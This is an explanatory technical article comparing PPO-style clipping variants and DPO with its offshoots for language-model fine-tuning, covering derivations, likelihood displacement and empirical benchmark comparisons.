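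To test whether limiting policy change matters in practice, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy on them. They used the very small learning rates typical of language models. Without any limit, the gap between the sampling and training probabilities kept growing until performance collapsed. They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent this, and found it was enough to block updates to tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These harmful updates never exceeded about 0.5% of the total.

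The low rate of clipping in *Back to Basics* does not itself show that clipping is unimportant. Removing clipping is a better test, and doing so was harmless there but harmful in later settings. In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained agents on six interactive tasks using samples from an outdated policy. On WebShop, a simulated online store, importance weights alone gave an average score of 40.9 over three runs, and scores varied enormously between runs. Adding PPO-style clipping raised the average to 74.8, with almost no variation. Clipping also improved the average on the other five tasks.

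Their own method caps the importance weights instead of clipping the loss as PPO does. It also corrects a bias from using old samples and penalizes KL divergence from the policy that generated them. It tied with clipping on WebShop and beat it on the navigation task BabyAI by 18.1 to 1.8. These agents needed some limit on how far the policy moves from its samples, but PPO's formula is only one way to provide it.

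### GRPO clips too, and raises the ceiling

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective, and Qi and colleagues even define PPO by its clipping and count GRPO as a variant. If a PPO run beats a GRPO run, clipping can't be the reason unless the two runs clip differently. Most recent work on clipping has used critic-free training.

One criticism in that work is that limiting the ratio restricts rare tokens too much. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Promising rare tokens therefore stay rare while common ones gain probability. *DAPO* links this to entropy collapse, in which the policy's responses to a prompt become nearly identical and it stops discovering better ones.

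DAPO's remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. The rare token's probability can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128, which is a tiny change in one batch but adds up over many. The developers added their techniques to GRPO one at a time and tested a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. Clip-higher raised the score from 36 to 38, a small part of the full recipe's improvement from 30 to 50. It also kept the responses more varied, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports a similar effect in another training run.

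Qi and colleagues found that removing both the upper and lower clipping limits worked best for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept the policy varied but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then entropy collapsed.

### CISPO: keep the token, cap its weight

The MiniMax team found the same bias with words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark where a model reconsiders its reasoning. These words were rare in the team's base model, so their ratios rose sharply after the first update. GRPO then clipped them, so they contributed nothing to the rest of the 16 rounds of updates on that batch. The team found DAPO's higher limit less effective in this setup.

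Their alternative, CISPO, caps the weight and keeps the gradient:

gradient = min(r, cap) · A · ∇log π

When a token with a positive advantage has a probability ratio of 1.5 and the cap is 1.2, PPO's gradient for that token is zero, while CISPO keeps the gradient with a weight of 1.2. *MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO matched DAPO on AIME 2024 with half as many training steps.

CISPO's drawback is that each update moves a token's probability further, however far it has already moved. Later experiments suggest that this can ruin training. In Qi and colleagues' stability test, training with capped weights collapsed sooner than training with uncapped ones. In the WebShop experiment, training with capped weights scored 0 in all three runs.

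Capping the weights sometimes works better than leaving them uncapped. It protects against a few very large gradients, but not against steady drift. Bai and colleagues also trained software engineering agents, with one run per setting. At the lower of two learning rates, the agent trained with uncapped weights solved 57.1% of test problems and the one trained with capped weights solved 52.3%. At double that rate, the uncapped run fell to 0.4%, while the capped run stayed at 51.5%.

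### GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, object to token-level ratios for a different reason. Importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but training sees only one token from each next-token distribution, so they argue that each weight mostly adds noise. Since the reward belongs to the whole response, their method, GSPO, also computes the ratio for the whole response:

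s = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Averaging over so many tokens keeps s very close to 1, so the limits have to be tight. They are 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 in the GRPO baseline. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest stay at 1, s is about 1.00041, just above the upper limit. With a positive advantage, GRPO would clip only that token, while GSPO would drop the entire response.

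GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster from the same amount of compute. It also trained a mixture-of-experts model without replaying the old policy's choice of subnetworks, a workaround that GRPO needed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing GSPO's importance weights while keeping its clipping left the learning curves almost unchanged. At least in that test, the benefit came from leaving out certain responses rather than from reweighting the rest.

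### DPPO: measure the probability that moved

Qi and colleagues still test each token separately, but they replace PPO's test, which uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a rare token goes from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, so PPO would block further increases even though less than 1% of the total probability has moved. If a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the total probability has moved, but PPO would allow further decreases because the ratio is about 0.81, just inside its range.

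DPPO blocks an update only if it would move the token's probability further from its old value and the distribution has already changed by more than a threshold. The simplest measure of that change is the absolute difference between the token's old and new probabilities, which takes almost no compute. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

DPPO learned faster and scored higher than GRPO with clip-higher in five mathematics setups, on models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also beat GRPO in two preference-training runs, so the form of the limit can affect chatbots as well as reasoning models. However, the reward model used in training also scored those two runs, and people wouldn't necessarily prefer the responses it scores higher.

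### Masking on both sides

PPO and DPPO both keep updates that would bring a token back toward its old probability. This makes sense if training changed the probability. In an asynchronous system, however, an extreme ratio may come from a very old sample or a numerical mismatch, and the update could be unreliable in either direction. The worst case is a token with a negative advantage and a high ratio, because PPO multiplies its weight by the ratio. At a ratio of 50, the token gets 50 times the normal weight.

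Two-sided masking discards every token whose ratio is outside the range, whatever the sign of its advantage:

weight = r if 1 − ε_low < r < 1 + ε_high, and 0 otherwise

With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, all four rows of the earlier table would have a gradient of zero. Such narrow limits also discard useful corrections, so developers choose much wider ranges. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes IcePop, which applies the mask to the mismatch between the sampling and training software, with limits of 0.5 and 5. Hou and colleagues developed SAO, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. SAO compares the current policy directly with the probabilities that the sampler recorded, and allows ratios from 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and from 0.2 to 4 for coding.

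In training the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, ordinary GRPO became unstable as the software mismatch grew, and IcePop stabilized it. Hou and colleagues report that GRPO with clip-higher collapsed after about 160 steps of asynchronous training, while GRPO with SAO's masking remained stable. A PPO variant with a critic but without that masking also collapsed quickly, so the critic did not make up for a poor limit on policy change.

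SAO's version of GRPO changed both the mask and the probabilities in the ratio's denominator, though, and the second change may matter just as much. An otherwise stable DPPO run collapsed when Qi and colleagues measured policy change from recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's own. But Bai and colleagues measured it from a separate, more recent copy of the policy, and their clipped runs trained steadily, so the best baseline may depend on the rest of the system.

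## How does DPO avoid both, and what does it give up?

DPO has the same objective as PPO, but it has no critic or clipping because it never estimates a gradient from samples of the policy it is training. Rafailov and colleagues first solved the objective analytically for any reward, then used the solution to turn preference data into a loss on the policy itself.

### From the objective to a loss on pairs

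For a prompt x, consider the policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and putting the result into the shared objective gives

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(r / β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, a response's probability relative to another's grows by a factor of about 2.7 if its reward is 0.1 points higher, and by a factor of about 22,000 if its reward is 1 point higher.

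Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it covers every possible response. But the equation also works in the other direction, from the policy to the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β · log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

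DPO puts the policy in training in place of the unknown π* and makes the recorded choices as probable as it can. If h is the preferred response's log ratio, log(π / π_ref), minus the rejected response's log ratio, then

loss = −log σ(β · h)

This is the reward model's loss with β times the log ratio in place of the score. Researchers call that quantity the implicit reward.

### What replaces the critic and the clipping

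The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇loss = −β · σ(−β · h) · [∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Each training step raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The weight on each pair, σ(−β · h), is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs it ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, h is 0, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log ratios are +0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred response and 0.61 times as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, β · h is 0.1, the loss is about 0.644 and the weight is 0.475. Reducing the loss to 0.13 would require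 an h of 20. Because log ratios add up over tokens, two responses of 200 tokens each would reach that h with a shift of only about 5% in each token's probability, up in the preferred response and down in the rejected one.

PPO needs a baseline because the reward of a single sampled response is noisy. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the canceled term, β · log Z(x), as a value function of the reference model. PPO would have to learn or estimate such a term to keep the variance of its gradient low.

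Clipping stops PPO from pushing a token's probability ever further in response to a single advantage estimate. In DPO, the weight on each pair partly serves this purpose, because it shrinks as the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one. The weight matters a good deal in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried an older method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without this weight, and on summarization it produced long strings of the word "when".

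DPO has no substitute for the critic's other function, credit assignment, because it gives every token in both responses the same weight. The two gradient terms cancel for tokens in any opening that the responses share word for word, but every other token contributes to the update.

### How the preferred response can lose probability

If both log ratios in the example above fall by 3, to −2.5 and −3.5, the gap h is still 1 and the loss is still 0.644. But the policy is now 8% as likely as the reference model to write the response that people preferred. The missing probability has gone to other responses, and the loss does not measure how good they are.

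This happens often. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell sharply after DPO, on test data as well as training data. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they reproduced it by training models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. This was mostly harmless because variants such as lower-case "yes" gained probability. When they trained the much smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

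They explain this by how a model picks a token, which is to compare its internal state with a stored vector for each token. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction cancels most of what makes either of them a negative answer. The remaining difference can point toward an unrelated token or even one with the opposite meaning.

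The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training on the difference between them moved probability toward compliance. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. The problem therefore lies partly in the data, so developers can reduce it without giving up DPO. An online method has another safeguard, because it would sample the new answers and score them.

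### IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

Each of these methods changes a different part of DPO.

**IPO** addresses preferences that look certain. If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model fits only with an infinite reward gap, and the best policy never writes B, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that this can easily happen by accident: a pair with one label looks certain even if 20% of people would disagree. They think reward models suffer less because developers regularize them, which keeps the scores finite. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes in a form equivalent to

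loss = (h − 1 / (2β))²

When β is 0.1, the target for h is 5, and training shrinks the gap if it exceeds that. IPO still controls only the gap, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

**KTO** drops the pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. For a good response the loss falls as its log ratio rises above a reference point z, and for a bad response it falls as the log ratio drops below z:

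loss = 1 − σ(β · (log ratio − z)) for a good response, and 1 − σ(β · (z − log ratio)) for a bad one

KTO's reference point is a rough estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and it works much like a baseline. Removing it lowered the score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K by 4 points. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Its gradient fades for responses that are very easy or very hard for the model, so it tends to ignore mislabeled examples, but it may also ignore difficult but correct ones.

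**ORPO**, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the reference model and the separate supervised stage. It trains on the preferred response with the ordinary supervised loss and adds a term that favors higher odds for the preferred response than for the rejected one. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier memory table, ORPO reduces total memory from 126 GB to 112 GB. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, ORPO scored 36.5 on GSM8K, against 40.0 for DPO and 53.5 for KTO, but these scores come from a single setup run by KTO's developers.

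**SimPO**, from Meng and colleagues in the same year, also has no reference model. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, so a response's length doesn't change its score by itself, and it requires the preferred response to score higher by a set margin. This average is also closer to what determines the text a model generates than a ratio to a reference model is. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites SimPO's strong benchmark results as one sign that the performance gap between online and offline training isn't fully explained by how well methods keep the policy close to the reference model.

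Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran PPO's clipped objective on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on six of seven models but worse on the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. Clipping can evidently be used without fresh samples or a learned reward. But preference training of any kind barely improved on supervised fine-tuning for models up to 7 billion parameters, so the ties at those sizes are weak evidence about which loss is better.

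### Does DPO allow solutions that PPO rules out?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO has a more basic flaw. For a given set of preference data, a policy is a PPO solution if it exactly maximizes the shared objective for some reward model that fits the data as well as possible, and a DPO solution if it minimizes the DPO loss. Their theorem states that every PPO solution is also a DPO solution, but some DPO solutions are not PPO solutions.

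That every PPO solution is a DPO solution follows from the derivation above. For the rest of the theorem, Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and a single comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the probability of y₂ is zero, however the remaining probability is distributed. A policy that writes y₃ 90% of the time is therefore a DPO solution, even though the preference data contains no comparisons with y₃. PPO can't reach that policy because its optimal policy rescales the reference model's probabilities, and the reference model gives y₃ a probability of zero.

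The example depends on that zero. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so the reference model also gives every response a positive probability, however small. Rafailov and colleagues assume this in their proof that DPO loses no generality. Under this assumption, let π be any DPO solution and define a reward r = β · log(π / π_ref). This reward fits the preference data as well as π does, so no reward model fits better. The best policy for this reward is π_ref · exp(r / β), which equals π. Every DPO solution is therefore also a PPO solution, and the two sets are the same.

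A modified example shows what this means. Let the reference probabilities be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, let β be 1, and let y₁ beat y₂ in three comparisons out of four, so that the best-fitting rewards are finite. A reward model fits these data perfectly if it scores y₁ above y₂ by log 3, or about 1.10. It can give y₃ any score at all:

| Reward for y₁, y₂, y₃ | Best policy for y₁, y₂, y₃ |
|---|---|
| 1.10, 0, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.21, 0.18 |
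| 1.10, 0, 4.28 | 0.075, 0.025, 0.90 |

Both policies generate y₁ three times as often as y₂, so both also minimize the DPO loss. PPO can reach the bad solution too, if its reward model overrates y₃.

Swamy and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and optimization is exact, the two approaches have the same solutions regardless of how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover. Xu and colleagues' theorem is correct for their example, but it doesn't establish that PPO has an advantage on real language models. Any advantage must come from conditions that real training doesn't meet.

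### What still separates them

One such condition is coverage. The preference data don't include y₃, so its final probability depends on how training affects responses outside the data. Xu and colleagues accept that reward models also misjudge responses unlike their training data. Their stronger argument is that PPO computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so the penalty reflects a drift toward y₃ when y₃ appears in the samples. DPO computes its log ratios only on responses in the dataset.

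DPO also gives up some of the learned reward's ability to generalize to new responses. A separate reward model computes a score from its internal representation of the whole response, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the exact tokens. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit reward was consistently worse at ranking responses in models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. Swamy and colleagues found the same even on held-out data similar to the training data, when they trained both kinds of reward from the same starting model on the same comparisons.

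Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on surface wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it, because the paraphrase uses different tokens. They trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. The separate reward models did better on paraphrased or translated test responses, but the implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

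Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. Swamy and colleagues favor the idea that judging a response is simpler than writing one, so a reward model needs less data than a policy does. Razin and colleagues tested a related claim on the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, where checking a route is easy but finding one is believed to be very hard. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but its policy failed to produce any valid routes. A policy can therefore learn to judge answers through its implicit reward without learning to write good ones. This weakens the simplest version of Swamy and colleagues' argument, but one artificial task can't show that reward models never need less data.

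Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, constructed a case where DPO learns less accurately than a separate reward model from the same data. Suppose a response has d measurable features and only k of them affect its quality. With n comparisons, the error of a reward model fitted to use only a few features shrinks roughly as k · log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of order d / n. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, the two differ by a factor of about 30, ignoring constants. The gap arises because DPO has to express the reward through the policy's probabilities, which can hide the fact that only a few features matter.

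They also compared the two methods with infinite data when one of the models is too limited to represent the right answer. If the policy is too limited, training a reward model and then doing exact reinforcement learning works at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. If the reward model is too limited, DPO works at least as well. The second case is a practical concern, since OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

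In practice, training doesn't optimize either objective exactly, and for PPO this can be an advantage. Suppose the reference model would write some nonsensical response once in a billion attempts, and the reward model scores it three points above the sensible ones. With β at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of that response by e³⁰, or about ten trillion, so the optimal policy would write almost nothing else. A PPO run that samples a million responses will probably never sample this one, so no update will directly make it more likely. DPO doesn't search for high-scoring responses either, but each update shifts the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, and offline training never samples those responses to check what they are.

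## What did direct comparisons of PPO and DPO find?

The first experiments, in 2023, favored DPO. A year later, two larger studies favored PPO, most clearly on programming problems. Among comparisons from 2025 and 2026, some favor PPO and others favor DPO. The results differ partly because the studies used different tasks and reward models, and partly because of how well researchers ran each method.

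### DPO's early lead

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure how well each method maximized the objective that PPO and DPO share. They trained models with each method at several penalty strengths and compared the average reward at equal KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's scores and DPO only on preference pairs.

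In theory, a well-optimized PPO run would at least have matched DPO, because no policy can earn more reward at a given KL divergence than the exact solution of the objective for the true reward. PPO's shortfall must therefore have come from poor optimization, even though the researchers had normalized its rewards and tuned its settings.

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks tokens). PPO's summaries got much worse at high temperatures. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's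 did 26% of the time.

The evidence from the third task, dialogue, is weaker because the researchers didn't train a PPO model for it. They tried a publicly available one but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned model with 2.8 billion parameters. As a substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this or better.

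### Dialogue and safety

Xu and colleagues supported their theoretical argument against DPO with experiments on Llama models of 7 billion to 34 billion parameters. Their PPO used GAE with λ set to 1, so the critic served only as a baseline. They made four updates on each batch of 512 responses, so clipping could affect at most three of those updates.

They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 human comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' answers to 100 queries. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. PPO won 42 times and DPO 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five, so this result is weak on its own. Human raters also favored PPO, preferring its answer 45% of the time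 and DPO's 29%. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored PPO highest as well, with an average of 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO and 0.532 for the starting model.

The researchers also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. It scored 0.678, closing more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO without a critic or clipping. PPO still won when GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses, by 36 to 28 with 36 ties.

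The second dataset, SafeRLHF, has more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They scored the results with the dataset's official evaluation models, which measure helpfulness relative to a published model called Beaver. In the main comparison on Llama 2, 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe and their helpfulness score was +1.69, compared with 95.8% and −2.86 for DPO. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% for safety, but its helpfulness score was −2.96, lower than the starting model's −2.12.

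PPO's lead in helpfulness looks large, but the two models had learned from different data. The DPO model came from a run that left out every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. The pairs of two safe responses were the ones that taught helpfulness. Xu and colleagues' appendix also has PPO results on the filtered data:

| Preference pairs used | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe |
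|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | +2.46 | 80.8% | +5.88 | 92.6% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

PPO is well ahead in the first two rows. In the last row, DPO is slightly safer and much more helpful, because PPO's reward model was trained only on safety and the policy often refused to answer.

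PPO was less sensitive than DPO to the starting model. The DPO runs in the table began from a model already trained on the dataset's safe responses. Without that step, DPO trained on all the pairs reached 55.4% for safety. PPO got its 99.5% without the step and 99.6% with it.

### Programming problems

PPO beat DPO by the widest margins on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of competitive programming problems. Each problem comes with tests, so neither method needed a learned reward model.

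The usual score for such problems is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs is correct. If each program has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. CodeContests results often use 10@1k instead. The model generates 1,000 programs for each problem, and researchers use the example tests in the problem statement to choose ten to run on the hidden tests. The problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes. A model can therefore do well on 10@1k even if most of its programs fail.

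These are Xu and colleagues' results for Code Llama, a version of Llama for programming:

| Test | Starting model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS introductory, 7B, pass@5 | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS introductory, 13B, pass@5 | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS introductory, 34B, pass@5 | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS competition level, 34B, pass@5 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, 34B, 10@1k | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

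At 7 billion parameters, PPO did slightly worse than its starting model at all three difficulty levels in APPS. At 34 billion, it raised the score at every level and more than doubled it at the hardest. It also scored 22.4% on CodeContests, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind system with 41 billion parameters. Iterative DPO didn't improve on the starting model at any size.

Ordinary DPO scored 0% on CodeContests. After one pass through the data, the model was writing meaningless code fragments. The starting model could already solve 15.2% of the problems, so this looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response, which might explain the failure, but Xu and colleagues didn't report whether this happened.

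PPO and DPO also trained on different data and feedback. PPO made up to 16 passes through the problems, writing new programs each time. On APPS, it received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. DPO on CodeContests made one pass through correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so it learned from code that the model hadn't written. For iterative DPO on APPS, the base model wrote five programs per problem, and the researchers used the tests to determine which were correct. If all five failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The gap between 22.4% and 0% therefore combines the effects of the loss, the source of the programs and the amount of training.

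Another of their experiments shows that the source of the programs can matter a lot. They ran both methods on APPS, starting from a 13-billion-parameter model that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, so its own programs were less like the training pairs. Average pass@5 was 0.24% for DPO and 13.8% for PPO, compared with 12.8% and 15.1% when they started from the fine-tuned model.

### Three changes that rescued PPO

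Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO was bad at code. It used batches of 64 responses, and on introductory APPS problems it cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score by more than half. The researchers then added three techniques, one after another:

- Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in a batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.
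- A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy.
- A moving reference model slowly follows the policy instead of staying frozen, so the KL penalty allows the policy to move further from where it began.

| | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS competition level, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@1k | HH-RLHF, outside reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
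| With advantage normalization | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| With large batches as well | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| With a moving reference as well | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

Xu and colleagues credit large batches with the greatest benefit, but on introductory APPS problems, advantage normalization added 20 points and large batches added 4. Normalization mainly recovered the performance lost under basic PPO, while the other two changes raised the model's score well above where it started. The researchers added the techniques in a single order, so the table can't show the effect of each one alone.

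In dialogue, basic PPO already achieved nearly all of the final gain, so a researcher who tested only on dialogue could easily miss how much these settings matter on other tasks.

Every PPO run in this ablation had both a critic and clipping, so the ablation doesn't measure what either contributes. That would require removing one and keeping everything else the same. The ablation does show that having both isn't enough, since basic PPO made the model much worse at APPS. None of the three techniques needs a critic or clipping, so a critic-free algorithm could use them too.

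### Better data mattered more than the algorithm

Later in 2024, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues started from a strong open model and varied one component of preference training at a time. They compared 14 preference datasets. Better preference data improved the results most, followed by the choice of algorithm, a better reward model, and finally extra unlabeled prompts for PPO training.

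PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% on general tasks. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. The best datasets contained varied, machine-written responses with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The quality of the preference judgments mattered more than the quality of the responses. A larger reward model improved mathematics performance by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere.

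This is a much smaller advantage for PPO than Xu and colleagues found on code. The smaller result is probably a better guide to ordinary preference training, because both methods could learn from the same comparisons and neither failed. A team with mediocre preference data would gain more from improving the data than from replacing DPO with PPO.

Shi and colleagues attribute the conflict between the early studies to the quality of the reward models. DPO outperformed PPO in the 2023 sentiment experiment, which used a weak reward model based on GPT-2 Large. PPO did better for Ivison and colleagues, who had a good reward model, and for Xu and colleagues, who had nearly perfect feedback from tests.

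The researchers tested the idea by training GPT-2 Large to give harmless answers, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when it could use the true reward and the researchers froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO won when reinforcement learning had to use a weak reward model and the whole policy could train.

The explanation fits most of the evidence, but not all. On the sentiment task, PPO did worse than DPO even when it had the true reward, so a weak reward model can't be the only cause. In Xu and colleagues' ablation, PPO's score on introductory APPS problems rose from 18.0% to 44.4% while the feedback stayed the same. PPO's results evidently depend on how well it optimizes the reward as well as on how good the reward is.

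### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few later studies compare PPO, with its critic, against offline DPO. Most change one of the two methods, so it is harder to tell whether PPO's advantage has lasted.

In the largest comparison, DPO did better than PPO, reversing the earlier result. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, mostly at Google Research. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for summarization and dialogue, and measured how often each trained model beat the supervised model it started from. Across the two tasks and two judges, DPO won 62% to 69% of the time and PPO won 54% to 59%, with a gap of 8 to 11 percentage points in each of the four comparisons. Each win rate came from only 200 prompts, and the researchers estimated that their judge was right about 70% of the time.

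Their DPO was online, however, so the result doesn't show that offline DPO beats PPO. Their search for good PPO settings covered the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, but not the batch size or advantage normalization. PPO might have done better if the search had included those too.

Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO restricts the model too much by combining clipping with a KL penalty. Their own results don't clearly support this, because a plain actor-critic method without clipping won 53% to 59% of the time, almost the same as PPO.

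*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO with training directly on a reward, using HH-RLHF and models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and shows how much a dialogue result can depend on the model. When training started from supervised models, DPO beat Qwen's standard chat model in 82.0% of decided comparisons, and direct reward training did so in 73.8%. With Gemma the order reversed, at 54.2% for DPO and 75.9% for direct reward training. When training started from the chat models, the reward method was ahead in both families by more than 20 points. These are win rates against the original chat models, so they don't measure how often one method would beat the other directly.

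*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on mathematics by training Qwen 2.5 models with the same code, problems and learning rate. The reinforcement learning method was a form of GRPO, so it had no critic. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 58.0% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for supervised training on correct solutions and 49.1% for offline DPO. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, 34.0% to 32.5%. Li thinks the larger model wrote enough correct solutions for reinforcement learning to build on.

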